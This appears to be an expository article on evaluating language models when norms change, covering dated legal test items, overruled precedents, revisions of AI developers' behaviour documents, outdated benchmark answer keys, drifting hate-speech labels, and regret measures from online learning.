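| Older, one provision | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50 / 35 | 47 / 45 | 73 / 56 | 73 / 48 |
| Older, one provision | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 / 15 | 64 / 63 | 79 / 73 | 81 / 68 |
| Older, one provision | DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 / 12 | 40 / 15 | 50 / 48 | 44 / 47 |
| Older, several provisions | ChatGPT-5.2 | 43 / 18 | 39 / 31 | 57 / 40 | 62 / 50 |
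| Older, several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 / 10 | 64 / 58 | 74 / 52 | 79 / 67 |
| Older, several provisions | DeepSeek v3.2 | 27 / 10 | 30 / 11 | 39 / 30 | 45 / 32 |

On the post-cutoff questions, neither model gave any answer with fully correct reasoning without retrieval, while about half of the answers with dated retrieval had it. Some failures without retrieval may come from the instructions, which told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided, although there were none, and to give a fixed refusal if the information was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 times, and excluding those refusals raises its share of correct outcomes from 24% to 30%. ChatGPT-5.1 never refused, so all of its errors were confident wrong answers, which are more dangerous for a user than refusals.

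The conditions also favoured retrieval. Each question contained a date that a simple text pattern could find, and the versions came from the same collection that the researchers used to write the questions. A real tenant might not give a date, and just ask whether an email will do. But the date filter does seem to matter, because accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed it for a subset of questions. How the program chose paragraphs mattered less, and on the post-cutoff questions the two methods didn't differ significantly on any criterion.

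Web search helped Claude a great deal and ChatGPT hardly at all. With web search, average outcome scores were also 0.20 to 0.24 points lower for questions about events before 30 October 2014 than for questions about later past events. In the other settings the difference was about 0.05 and not statistically significant. Prior and colleagues suspect that search engines favour recent pages and so return the current statute. That is plausible, but old versions may also be harder to find online. The researchers describe the evidence that the models themselves are biased towards recent law as mixed.

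All five models date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models perform. A model trained on text from 2025 may well produce the new tenancy rule without help, but it would still have to identify the old rule on blood samples as the one that applies to a case from 2017.

Some of the post-cutoff amendments may not have been entirely new even to the models in the study, because the pipeline selected them by the date they took effect. The tenancy amendment, for example, became law in October 2024, just before the cutoff, and the bill had been public for longer. An evaluator who wants rules that a model cannot have seen should record both when the legislature first published the proposal and when the rule took effect.

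### Scoring the version separately from the outcome

A model can answer a yes-or-no question correctly for the wrong reason. In the tenancy case, it might reply that the objection is valid because an email counts as writing. The conclusion is correct, but the explanation gets the old rule wrong and leaves out the new one. In the blood sample case, a model can also reach the correct result from the false premise that the police can never order a sample.

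Prior and colleagues point out that random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so a score of 40% is worse than it seems. Models that rely on outdated law should do worse than chance here, because the reviewers removed questions on which the old and new law led to the same result. Someone who knew the old law perfectly but had never heard of the amendments would get every outcome wrong on the remaining yes-or-no questions. If a model applies the old rule correctly to 40 out of 100 such questions and guesses on the other 60, it will get about 30 outcomes right without knowing any of the current rules. Its score will go up if it then forgets some of the old law and guesses more often.

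The version scores give a rough idea of how often this happened. ChatGPT-5.1, working alone, got 46 of the 115 outcomes right but received a perfect version score on only 16 answers, so at least 30 of its correct outcomes lacked a fully correct version.

The two scores can move in opposite directions. On the older single-provision questions, web search raised ChatGPT-5.2's version score from 35% to 45%, while its share of correct outcomes fell from 50% to 47%. An evaluator who looked only at outcomes would conclude that search hadn't helped. With retrieval by table of contents, DeepSeek applied the right version slightly more often than it reached the right result, so it sometimes had the right law and still got the answer wrong. A developer would fix errors in finding the law with better sources and errors in applying it with better legal reasoning.

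Grading which version of a rule a model applied takes more judgement than grading a yes-or-no answer. A legal expert independently marked 192 answers, and agreement with the judge model was highest for outcomes (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) and lowest for the provisions cited (0.55). Agreement was also weaker for answers given alone or with web search than for answers based on retrieved statutes, so the marks are least certain in the settings where the models did worst. An evaluator can make grading easier by asking the model to state which version it is applying and when that version took effect.

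### Overruled court decisions

In countries where precedent is binding, a court can change the law without anybody amending a statute, so the evaluator has to know which earlier decisions a ruling displaced. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models can identify those decisions from the ruling itself. They used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the majority in the later case explicitly overruled the earlier one, and gave each model the full text of the later opinion, typically over 17,000 words.

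When Zhang and colleagues asked five models which earlier cases an opinion had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete answer 73% of the time and GPT-5 did so 71% of the time. The other three models ranged from 1% to 33%. A common error was to find only one of several overruled cases. For *Payne v. Tennessee*, one response named the 1989 precedent but left out the one from 1987. A model that made this mistake in practice could keep treating the 1987 decision as good law.

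The researchers also asked whether the later case had overruled the earlier one, which was always true, and whether the earlier had overruled the later, which was always false. GPT-5 scored 75% on the first question and 100% on the second. Qwen3, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 1% and 97%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models know an earlier case can't overrule a later one but often fail to follow the opinion. The scores on the second question are weak evidence that the models know this, since a model that answered "false" to everything would score 100%. Mixing true and false items within each task would have prevented this problem.

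GPT-5 was much better on recent rulings. It found the overruled cases in 82% of opinions issued since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of those from before 1882, though the last figure is based on only 17 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores varied less, from 75% down to 65%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to archaic language and to training data that consist mostly of modern texts. They grouped the pairs by the date of the later decision and didn't measure the gap between the two decisions, although Prior and colleagues cite the study as a test of recency bias in which accuracy falls as that gap grows. Zhang and colleagues also never asked a model to apply a precedent to a dispute from a specified date, so the study tests how well models read rulings but not how they choose between an old rule and a new one.

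The dataset leaves out precedents that later courts narrowed or discredited without explicitly overruling them. These precedents have no clear end date, so a test writer would do better to avoid them or accept more than one answer.

### Developers' behaviour documents

The same question arises with the documents in which AI developers describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, because both companies revise them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record updates to the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The current version dates from 29 October 2026, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values. Anthropic has made fewer wholesale changes. It published its first constitution in May 2023 and, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic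 releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reported, replaced it in January 2026.

The right version again depends on the question. An evaluator judging a complaint about a conversation in November 2025 should use the text that was public then. This is possible because OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) for that October is still online at its own dated address. A business choosing a model today will care about the current version. A researcher who wants to know whether training worked needs the version the developer trained the model to follow. That version may be older than the other two, and the developer may not have disclosed it.

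Guo and Wolfe (2026) presented OpenAI's test of how well its models follow the Model Spec in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. The test has 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses. A grader model reads the Spec, the conversation and a short rubric, then rates the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

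Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that some of the improvement is to be expected because the Spec changed after OpenAI trained its older models. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so its 72% doesn't measure how well it followed the guidance of its own time. To measure that, OpenAI would have to grade the same replies against the May 2024 Spec.

Guo and Wolfe published the result for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026 without naming the version of the Spec they used, but the release notes show no update between December 2025 and August 2026. If they used the December text, OpenAI has since replaced it twice. The 87% is still good evidence of how closely the model followed the rules of that period, and it remains relevant wherever the rules are the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October text with the previous version and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and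 the order of authority fundamentally the same. The score doesn't measure how the model would do on material added in October, such as the guidance on using context and memories, and it may include failures on rules that no longer exist.

Some rules are retired without being replaced. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October update retired much of the detailed style guidance. A test item based only on a retired rule has no correct answer under the current version, so an evaluator should remove it from a test of current compliance instead of looking for a new answer.

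It can be hard to tell whether a revision changes the correct behaviour. The principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions used to have root-level authority, which users cannot override. In October OpenAI moved it to user level, so users can now override it. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to free up disk space by the quickest route and not to bother reporting what it deletes. On a literal reading, silent deletion would break the old rule but could be acceptable under the new one. However, Mowshowitz reports a response from Claude Opus that the change made no practical difference, given what users could already do. The new version also has a root-level instruction to treat side effects as real unless told otherwise. Using this test item to compare the two versions would first require a human ruling on the correct behaviour under each.

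A change of name can also hide a change of substance. In September 2025 OpenAI renamed the highest level of authority from "Platform" to "Root". The same edit placed it above "System", which until then had equal authority, so the correct response to a conflict between the two could change.

Existing models may not yet conform to a newly published spec. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), citing Reuters, reports OpenAI as saying that its current models don't yet fully reflect the October Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. A low score against that version could therefore show how far a model is from OpenAI's latest aims without showing that it has got worse. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* similarly warns that Claude may not always live up to it. The constitution also covers only the company's mainline, general-access models, so an evaluator of a specialised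 model has to check that it applies before considering its date.

The date on a web page may differ from the date a rule took effect. Anthropic keeps a public list of the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers the company's own handling of catastrophic risks. The page is dated 2 December 2026, but the newest version listed, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May, so it applied until 7 July. With a list like this and marked-up copies of each revision, an evaluator can reconstruct the rule for any date. More developers should publish their behaviour documents in this form.

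### Writing a dated item

A test item about a changing rule needs the date of the facts, the version of the rule that applies, the period when that version is in force, and the answer under each version.

1. **Put the fact date in the question.** If the story contains several events, pick the one that determines the applicable rule. In one of Prior and colleagues' questions, an auditor negligently approves faulty accounts in March 2020 and the company later loses €1.2 million. The date of the negligence decides the case: the liability limit was then €1 million, and it has since risen to €1.5 million.
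2. **List the versions.** Record the first and last day of each, using the dates on which they took effect and not the dates of announcement. If several provisions matter, do this for each of them, since they may have changed at different times.
3. **Check for exceptions.** Read the amending law for rules about earlier events. If a milder criminal law or a later ruling could affect the result, add the date of the judgment to the question.
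4. **Write the answer under every version, with the reason.** If the answers are the same, the item can't reveal which version the model used from the outcome alone.
5. **Mark the answer that applies and label the others.** The grader can then tell a stale answer from one that applies a new rule too early, and both from an ordinary mistake.
6. **Ask a second expert to check the item against the official text.**

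The records for the two German cases would look like this.

| | Emailed objection | Blood sample |
|---|---|---|
| Fact date | 20 February 2025 | 3 March 2017 |
| Provision | Civil Code, section 574b | Code of Criminal Procedure, section 81a |
| Validity of the applicable version | From 1 January 2025 | Until 23 August 2017 |
| Answer under the earlier version | Invalid, because there is no signature | Unlawful, because a judge was available |
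| Answer under the later version | Valid, because text form is enough | Lawful, because the police may decide |
| Correct answer | Valid | Unlawful |

Each item is worth pairing with a second that has the same facts but a date on the other side of the amendment. If the police stop the same driver in March 2018, ordering the blood sample is lawful. A model that always applies the newest rule will get one of the two right, and so will a model that knows only the old rule. Giving credit only when both answers are correct catches both errors and cuts the success rate of random guessing from 50% to 25%.

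## Scoring against a fixed answer key

Once each item has a date and a correct answer, the simplest policy is to leave the key alone, as most published benchmarks do.

### Where a fixed key works well

Besides keeping scores comparable, a fixed key reduces the role of chance when two models answer the same items. Suppose an old model gets 800 of 1,000 items right and a new one gets 840. If each model had answered a separate random set of 1,000 items, the standard error of the four-point difference would be about 1.7 points. When both answer the same set, only the items on which one succeeds and the other fails affect the difference. If the new model loses 60 items that the old one got right and gains 100 others, the standard error is:

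√[(0.06 + 0.10 − 0.04²) / 1000] ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 points

The 60 lost items matter in themselves because users may have relied on those answers. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call them negative flips. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong, which here is 60/800, or 7.5%. In each of five updates to small open-weight models, the new version failed 17 to 40 of the tasks that the old version had solved on one programming benchmark.

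*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that companies in regulated industries keep a frozen test set of important cases and past failures. They would rerun it whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change, to check for new factual errors, weaker refusals and leaks of sensitive data.

But when a norm has changed, a negative flip can be an improvement. A new model that has learned the 60-day rule for rent increases will get the notice item "wrong" on the 2025 key, and this will count as a regression. An evaluator should check flipped items against the current rule before asking the developer to correct the model's answers.

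A fixed key is also the right choice for norms that should not change. Suppose an evaluator tests whether models refuse to help make nerve agents, and takes the key from each developer's latest policy. If a developer gradually relaxes both its policy and its model, the score will stay at 100%. With a key written at the start, the score would fall. The evaluator has to justify treating a norm as permanent, but the absolute prohibitions that OpenAI left unchanged in its October 2026 Model Spec are reasonable candidates.

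Even if such a norm stays the same, the questions that test it can become outdated. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) used language models to rewrite the harmful requests in a 2024 safety benchmark and add new risk categories, then tested 14 models on both versions in English. Scores, where 1 means refusing every request, averaged 0.06 lower on the new version. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and DeepSeek V3.2 from 0.69 to 0.49, so the old requests had made both look safer than they were.

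The rankings on the two versions have a correlation of about 0.80, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation is this high largely because the three safest models and the least safe one kept their places. Among the ten models in between, it is only about 0.45. The old test could still identify a very unsafe model, but it was much less useful for choosing between average ones.

A key based on written rules can also remain correct indefinitely if it specifies which version of the rules it tests. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark based on regulations, interprets its results relative to the source versions used to build it. But as the rules change, such a key may become a test of historical knowledge. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), researchers changed the year in questions about clinical guidelines so that an earlier guideline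 applied. Models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on current guidelines. A low score on such questions doesn't mean that a model gives bad advice today.

### How to measure ageing

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how outdated the answer keys of five popular factual benchmarks had become, and how this affected the scores of eight models released in 2023 and 2024. One key still gave China as the world's most populous country after India had overtaken it. These benchmarks test facts rather than norms, but an answer key handles both in the same way.

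A language model first picked out the time-sensitive items, those with a verifiable answer that can change. On 18 and 19 July 2025, an automated search of Wikipedia and the wider web looked up the current answers. Another model then judged whether pairs of answers stated the same fact. For each time-sensitive item, let y be the key's answer, y* the current answer and m the model's answer. The three measures are:

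- Dataset Drift Score = share of items with y ≠ y*
- Evaluation Misleading Rate = share of items with m = y* and m ≠ y
- Temporal Alignment Gap = (share with m = y*) − (share with m = y)

The first measure describes only the key. The second, the misleading rate, counts current answers that the key marks wrong. A model can also get credit for a stale answer that matches the key. The third measure, the gap, accounts for both errors: it is the misleading rate minus the share of answers that are stale but earn credit. A positive gap means that the fixed key underrates the model's current knowledge, and a negative gap means that the key overrates it.

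On the time-sensitive items in Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer 37.0% of the time and the answer key 23.9% of the time. Its misleading rate, the share of items on which it matched only the current answer, was 24.1%, the highest for any model and benchmark in the study. It matched both answers on 12.9% of items and only the outdated key on 11.0%. The gap between its two scores is therefore 24.1 − 11.0 = 13.1 points, or 13.0 when calculated from unrounded figures.

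Jiang and colleagues report that between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive answers were outdated. Both ends of this range are probably mistakes, because they contradict the models' scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer 77.8% of the time. It matched the current answer but not the answer key 17.1% of the time, so it matched both 60.7% of the time. The key was up to date in those cases, so at most 39.3% of it can have been outdated, far less than the reported 63.8%.

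The reported outdated share for Natural Questions, 24.2%, is too low. GPT-4o-mini matched exactly one of the two answers, the key or the current answer, on 35.1% of items, and the two must differ on all of these. Both doubtful figures match, to two decimal places, the accuracy of another model, Qwen2.5-14B, on the same benchmark, which suggests a copying error.

| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive share of items | Outdated share of these, as reported | Range consistent with GPT-4o-mini's scores | Outdated share of all items |
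|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37% | 32–68% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 64% | 30–39% | 4–5% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24% | 35–87% | at least 3.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 37% | 31–72% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28% | 29–82% | 3.2% |

The last column uses the reported share where it is plausible, and the range for BoolQ and Natural Questions. SelfAware's reported share is one point below its range, which mistakes by the judge model could explain. A safer summary is that about a third of the study's time-sensitive answers were outdated, possibly more on Natural Questions.

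A benchmark's age poorly predicted how outdated it was. TriviaQA, the oldest of the five, had the same reported drift score as TruthfulQA, which is five years newer. TriviaQA also had the fewest outdated items as a share of all its items, because few of its questions have answers that change.

Measurement errors could bias these figures in either direction. People checked 105 of the refreshed answers and found about 90% accurate, an error rate of about 10.5%. If every wrong answer made a correct key look outdated, TriviaQA's 37% would fall to (0.37 − 0.105) / (1 − 0.105), or about 30%. But a search can also return an old page that agrees with the old key, which would hide a real change in the answer. The selection of time-sensitive questions missed none in a check of 150, but the published accuracy figures imply that about one in six of the questions it picked had answers that don't change.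 Including these questions makes the average key look less outdated than it is.

### The effect on the total score

The 24% misleading rate covers only time-sensitive items, so the effect on a benchmark's total score is smaller. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 100 are time-sensitive, and a model performs on those 100 as GPT-4o-mini did on Natural Questions. The fixed key marks 24 current answers wrong, which lowers the total score by 2.4 percentage points, and accepts 11 stale answers, which raises it by 1.1. The model's score is therefore 1.3 points too low.

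Jiang and colleagues offer two corrections to the total score. If A is accuracy on the whole benchmark and s is the time-sensitive share, then:

- gap-adjusted accuracy = A + s × Temporal Alignment Gap
- misleading-adjusted accuracy = A + s × Evaluation Misleading Rate

The first is correct for an evaluator who wants to know how well a model matches today's answers. The second restores the lost credit without removing credit for stale answers, so it gives the score under a key that accepts either the old or the new answer. Such a key could be reasonable during a transition period but is otherwise too lenient.

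A fixed key can distort a comparison between two models more than it distorts either model's score, because it can lower one score and raise the other. On BoolQ's time-sensitive items, Llama-3-8B beat Qwen2.5-14B 66% to 59% when scored against the key, but Qwen won 64% to 54% when scored against current answers. This swing of more than 16 points shrinks to about 2.3 points on the whole benchmark, which could still reverse the order of two models with similar totals.

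BoolQ was designed to test reading and normally supplies a passage with each question. When the researchers included these passages, GPT-4o-mini's gap went from +4 points to −15, because many passages contain outdated facts and the model followed them. Marking it down for this would be unfair if the task is to answer from the passage, so an answer key that is too outdated to test knowledge can still be suitable for testing reading.

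The eight models are now old. Newer models are trained on more recent data, so these keys would probably mark more of their up-to-date answers wrong, unless the models have memorised the published answers.

The same comparison works for professional norms. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) collected 512 medical questions on which the verdict of systematic reviews had changed, and scored eight models' answers against both the old and the new verdicts. The models scored higher against the old verdicts, so using those as a fixed key would have overstated how well the models reflect current evidence. The researchers acknowledge that a model can also give an old verdict because it misread the question.

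When an answer key is based on a written policy, experts can measure its ageing without a web search. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes how experts at the company relabel a fixed set of content when the safety policy changes, then compare the old and new labels. The share of labels that change is a drift score for the whole key. Some of the changes will come from experts changing their minds about borderline cases, as the kidney study participants did, so it would help to have the experts relabel a sample under the old policy too.

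### Hate speech as a changing social norm

In Britain, "gammon" used to mean only ham, but it is now also a political insult. Some communities have also reclaimed words that were once slurs. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fixed hate speech benchmarks predict how well models cope with such changes, by running 20 models on four established benchmarks and two time-sensitive tests.

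The first test used Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset covering 2017 to 2022. The models labelled each post "respectful" or "toxic", and the researchers scored the models separately for each year. Because the dates refer to the posts and each post has a single correct label, the test tracks changes in what people wrote more closely than changes in what readers found hateful.

The second used 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that one used a new word, such as "doomscrolling", and the other used an older term with the same meaning. The correct label should be the same for both, but six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9%. It is unclear how many of these changes happened because the words were new, since an ordinary synonym might also change some labels. A model can also get a perfect result by giving every sentence the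 same label, as a few did.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues report eight correlations between the models' rankings on the fixed and time-sensitive tests. Seven are negative, from −0.31 to −0.07, and one is +0.19. They conclude that fixed benchmarks don't reliably predict results on time-sensitive ones. However, all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero. One runs from −0.60 to 0.11, which is compatible with a fairly strong negative relationship or a weak positive one. The correlations therefore don't establish that models with high fixed scores do worse on changing language.

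The figures also appear to be wrong. Ranking the 20 models by the scores published in the same paper gives correlations of 0.66 to 0.75 between the fixed benchmarks and the yearly test, and 0.57 to 0.68 between the fixed benchmarks and accuracy on the sentences with new words. The fixed keys therefore separated strong models from weak ones fairly well.

Different models came first on the benchmark HateCheck and on the yearly posts. A version of the language model RoBERTa, trained on hate speech written to fool classifiers, ranked first of 20 on HateCheck but ninth on the yearly posts. GPT-4o ranked fifth on HateCheck and first on the yearly posts. Time may not explain the difference in rankings, since the tests also differ in where the text came from and what kind of hate speech it contains. An evaluator could isolate the effect of time by building tests from the same source in different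 years, with the same labelling procedure.

### What an average over several years can hide

Di Bonaventura and colleagues summarise the yearly test by averaging the scores from all six years. Suppose one model scores 0.65 every year, while another falls steadily from 0.80 to 0.50. Both average 0.65, but the first is a better choice for next year. The standard deviation would show that the second model's scores vary, but not whether they rose or fell. An evaluator should therefore publish the score for each year and pay most attention to the latest.

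A falling yearly score may not mean that the model has trouble with newer language, though. The paper's example is mT0-large, whose score on hateful posts fell from 0.50 to 0.38 while its score on other posts rose from 0.55 to 0.63. The measure is F1, which combines the share of hateful posts that the model catches with the share of its accusations that are right:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of hateful posts the model flags, FP the number of harmless posts it flags, and FN the number of hateful posts it misses. If hateful posts become rarer, FP grows relative to TP and the score falls, even if the model still flags the same share of each kind of post.

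This is what seems to have happened. One of the models, FLAN-T5-small, never correctly flagged a hateful post and apparently labelled everything respectful. For a model like that, the F1 score on harmless posts depends only on their share of the sample, p:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p), so p = F1 / (2 − F1)

Its score of 0.671 in 2017 gives p = 0.50, and its score of 0.828 in 2022 gives p = 0.71, so the hateful share fell from about 50% to 29%. Given these shares, mT0-large's scores imply that it flagged about 49% of hateful posts and 44% of harmless ones in both years, which means it was a poor classifier throughout but didn't get worse.

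GPT-4o had the best average, 0.71, but its score on hateful posts dropped from 0.76 to 0.60. By the same calculation, it caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, while its false alarm rate on harmless posts rose from 31% to 36%. That rise could be due to chance, because the 2017 scores appear to come from only about 120 posts. Detection and false alarm rates for each year would have shown this directly, since neither depends on how common hateful posts are.

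### Signs that a fixed key has expired

Benchmark developers rarely announce that a key is out of date. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks. Four had not updated theirs since publication and did not plan to. They cited the cost and the lack of incentive, and one said he didn't know whether anyone was using his. The fifth estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes. The interviewees were recruited mostly through professional contacts, and such a small group can't represent the field. But Li and colleagues also point out that benchmarks have no equivalent of the notices that warn programmers to stop using old software.

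Evaluators therefore have to look for signs that the answer key is out of date. For a law or a written policy, the clearest sign is a new version that changes the answer to an item. Another is that several new models independently give the same "wrong" answer to an item that older models got right. The new models may share a mistake or may have learned the new rule, and checking a few such items takes little effort.

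Missing questions are harder to spot, because every existing answer may still be correct. Naphade and colleagues used recent regulations and safety commitments to add 21 risk categories that the 2024 benchmark lacked, including theft of model weights and autonomous cyberattacks. A drift score for the benchmark's existing items would not have shown these gaps.

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists seven reasons to retire a benchmark. The closest to a changing norm is semantic drift, a change in the meaning of the task or its labels. Others include models memorising the items, a high rate of labelling errors, and saturation, where scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. A saturated key can still be useful for detecting regressions, but the evaluator has to know why a model scored 100%. In tests by Naphade and colleagues, GPT-5.5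 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because a filter blocked every request before it reached the model.

San Joaquin and colleagues do not say how many outdated items are too many, but there is a simple limit for comparing two models. If k of n items are outdated, correcting them can change each model's score by at most k/n and the difference between the two by at most 2k/n, because one model may lose points on the same items where the other gains them. In TriviaQA, where 0.8% of items are outdated, correcting them could not reverse a lead of more than 1.6 points. In TruthfulQA, where 7.2% are outdated, the lead would have to exceed 14.4 points. These are worst cases and the real effect is usually much smaller, but an evaluator should check the outdated items before relying on a lead below the limit.

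## Scoring against an answer key that moves

Unlike a fixed key, a moving key stays valid when the norm changes. The evaluator repeats the test in every period, marks the answers against that period's norm, and gets a series of scores. To judge the whole series, the evaluator must choose a baseline to compare it with. Researchers in online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies systems that must keep answering as conditions change, face the same choice and measure performance as regret.

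### Three models over twelve months

Suppose an evaluator asks three models the same question every month for a year. The correct answer is A for the first six months and B for the last six. Model X always answers A, and model Z always answers B. Model Y answers A through month 8 and B after that. The first four rows of the table count the models' errors under different baselines. The last row gives static regret, a model's errors on the moving key minus the errors of the best fixed answer.

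| Baseline | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key fixed in month 1 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Moving key, all 12 months | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Moving key, months 7 to 12 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Moving key, month 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Static regret | 0 | −4 | 0 |

X scores highest on the fixed key because A is still correct on that key in December. Y scores highest on the moving key because it was wrong only in the two months before it caught up. Z scores highest in the second half of the year, but it didn't adapt. It gave the new answer all year, and the shorter test leaves out the six months when that answer was wrong. Someone choosing a model to use in January might reasonably care only about month 12, when Y and Z tie, but one month doesn't show which of them would cope with the next change.

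The static regret row is the easiest to misread. Always answering A or always answering B produces six errors on the moving key, so six is the fewest errors an unchanging answer can make. X and Z also make six errors, so they score zero, which looks perfect even though both were wrong half the time. Y's score is negative because it made fewer errors than any unchanging answer could.

The results also depend on when the norm changes. If B had become correct in month 4, the errors on the moving key would have been 9, 5 and 3, and Z would have beaten Y. Y would still be the only one of the three that responded to the change, but five months late.

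### Static regret, dynamic regret and path length

In symbols, for a test with T rounds:

Static regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(xₜ) − minₓ Σₜ ℓₜ(x)

Dynamic regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(xₜ) − Σₜ ℓₜ(uₜ)

Each sum runs from t = 1 to T. The system's answer in round t is xₜ, and ℓₜ is that round's loss function, which assigns a loss to every possible answer. In the example, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. The "min" term is the total loss of the single answer x that does best over all the rounds. In dynamic regret, the comparator's answer uₜ can differ from round to round.

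If the comparator is the true sequence of correct answers, its loss is zero, and dynamic regret is the number of errors on the moving key, here 6, 2 and 6. The evaluator can also pick a less demanding comparator, such as a careful clerk who checks the rules at the end of each month and would have been wrong only in month 7. Measured against the clerk, the regrets are 5, 1 and 5, so a buyer can see that Y made one more error than a person doing the job by hand would have.

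Path length measures how far the comparator moves:

P = Σₜ ‖uₜ − uₜ₋₁‖, for t = 2 to T

The double bars stand for the distance between two successive answers. With A coded as 0 and B as 1, the example has a path length of 1, because the correct answer changes once. For a norm measured as a percentage, such as public support for a rule, a rise from 40% to 55% adds 0.15 to the path length whether it takes one month or ten. *Online Learning with Shifting and Drifting Experts* (Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz, 2010) distinguishes comparators that shift from ones that drift. Counting the changes works well for a statute that changes abruptly, but a gradual trend could count as a change in every round, so path length describes it better.

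### How much regret is unavoidable

Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) traces work on changing comparators back to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994, correcting the many papers that credit the idea of dynamic regret to a 2003 paper by Martin Zinkevich. Littlestone and Warmuth introduced tracking regret, which compares a system with a comparator that may change at most a given number of times, though they bounded the number of mistakes instead of the regret.

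*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) extended this to other kinds of loss. Its algorithm combines the predictions of n "experts", which can be any sources of answers. The comparator divides the T rounds into k + 1 segments and uses the best expert in each. For suitable loss functions, the algorithm's extra loss is at most of the order of k log n + k log(T/k), so the bound on the extra loss per change grows only slowly with the number of experts and the length of the test. In the twelve-month example, "always A" and "always B" would be the two experts, and the best comparator would switch between them once.

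*Tracking the Best Linear Predictor* (Herbster and Warmuth, 2001) covers comparators that blend several experts, with a penalty for the distance the comparator moves. *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) studies a more general problem in which the learner chooses a point, sees that round's loss function, and adjusts. Taking a small step each round in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss gives dynamic regret of at most order √T × (1 + P).

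Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, reduced this to √(T(1 + P)) and proved that no method can improve on that order in the worst case. With 10,000 rounds and a path length of 99, the older formula gives 10,000, or one unit of regret per round, while the newer one gives 1,000, or a tenth of a unit. (Both figures ignore constants.)

The improvement comes from not having to guess the right step size. A learner that takes large steps catches up quickly after a change but overreacts when nothing has happened, while one that takes small steps overreacts less but catches up slowly. The new method, Ader, runs several copies of the learner, each with twice the step size of the one before. It takes a weighted average of their answers, and copies with lower losses gain weight. For 10,000 rounds, it needs eight copies.

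Dividing the bound by T gives a bound on the average regret per round, √((1 + P)/T). This shrinks towards zero as the test gets longer if P grows more slowly than T. If the norm changes at nearly every step, P grows in proportion to T and the bound doesn't shrink towards zero. Suppose, for example, that a fair coin decides each month whether A or B is correct, and the system has to answer before the toss. Any system will be wrong half the time on average, while a comparator that knows every result makes no errors, so the expected regret is T/2, or 1/2 per round.

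Frequent change is less of a problem when it is predictable. A minimum wage that rises every April by a published formula has a long path length, but a system that knows the formula can follow it. Zhang, Lu and Zhou cover such cases by giving the learner a model of how the comparator moves, so only departures from the model count towards the path length.

These bounds describe long-run behaviour and are of little use for a short test. If x is the probability of answering B, Zhang, Lu and Zhou's bound, with constants included, is about 15 errors for twelve rounds and one change, which is more than the twelve errors a system could make. Over 10,000 rounds with one change, the bound is about 436 errors, or 4.4%, which is low enough to be useful.

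### Regret over shorter periods

Adaptive regret shows whether a system did badly during some particular stretch of the test. Hazan and Seshadhri proposed it in 2007 as the largest static regret over any run of consecutive rounds:

Adaptive regret = max over all r ≤ s of [ Σₜ ℓₜ(xₜ) − minₓ Σₜ ℓₜ(x) ], with both sums from t = r to s

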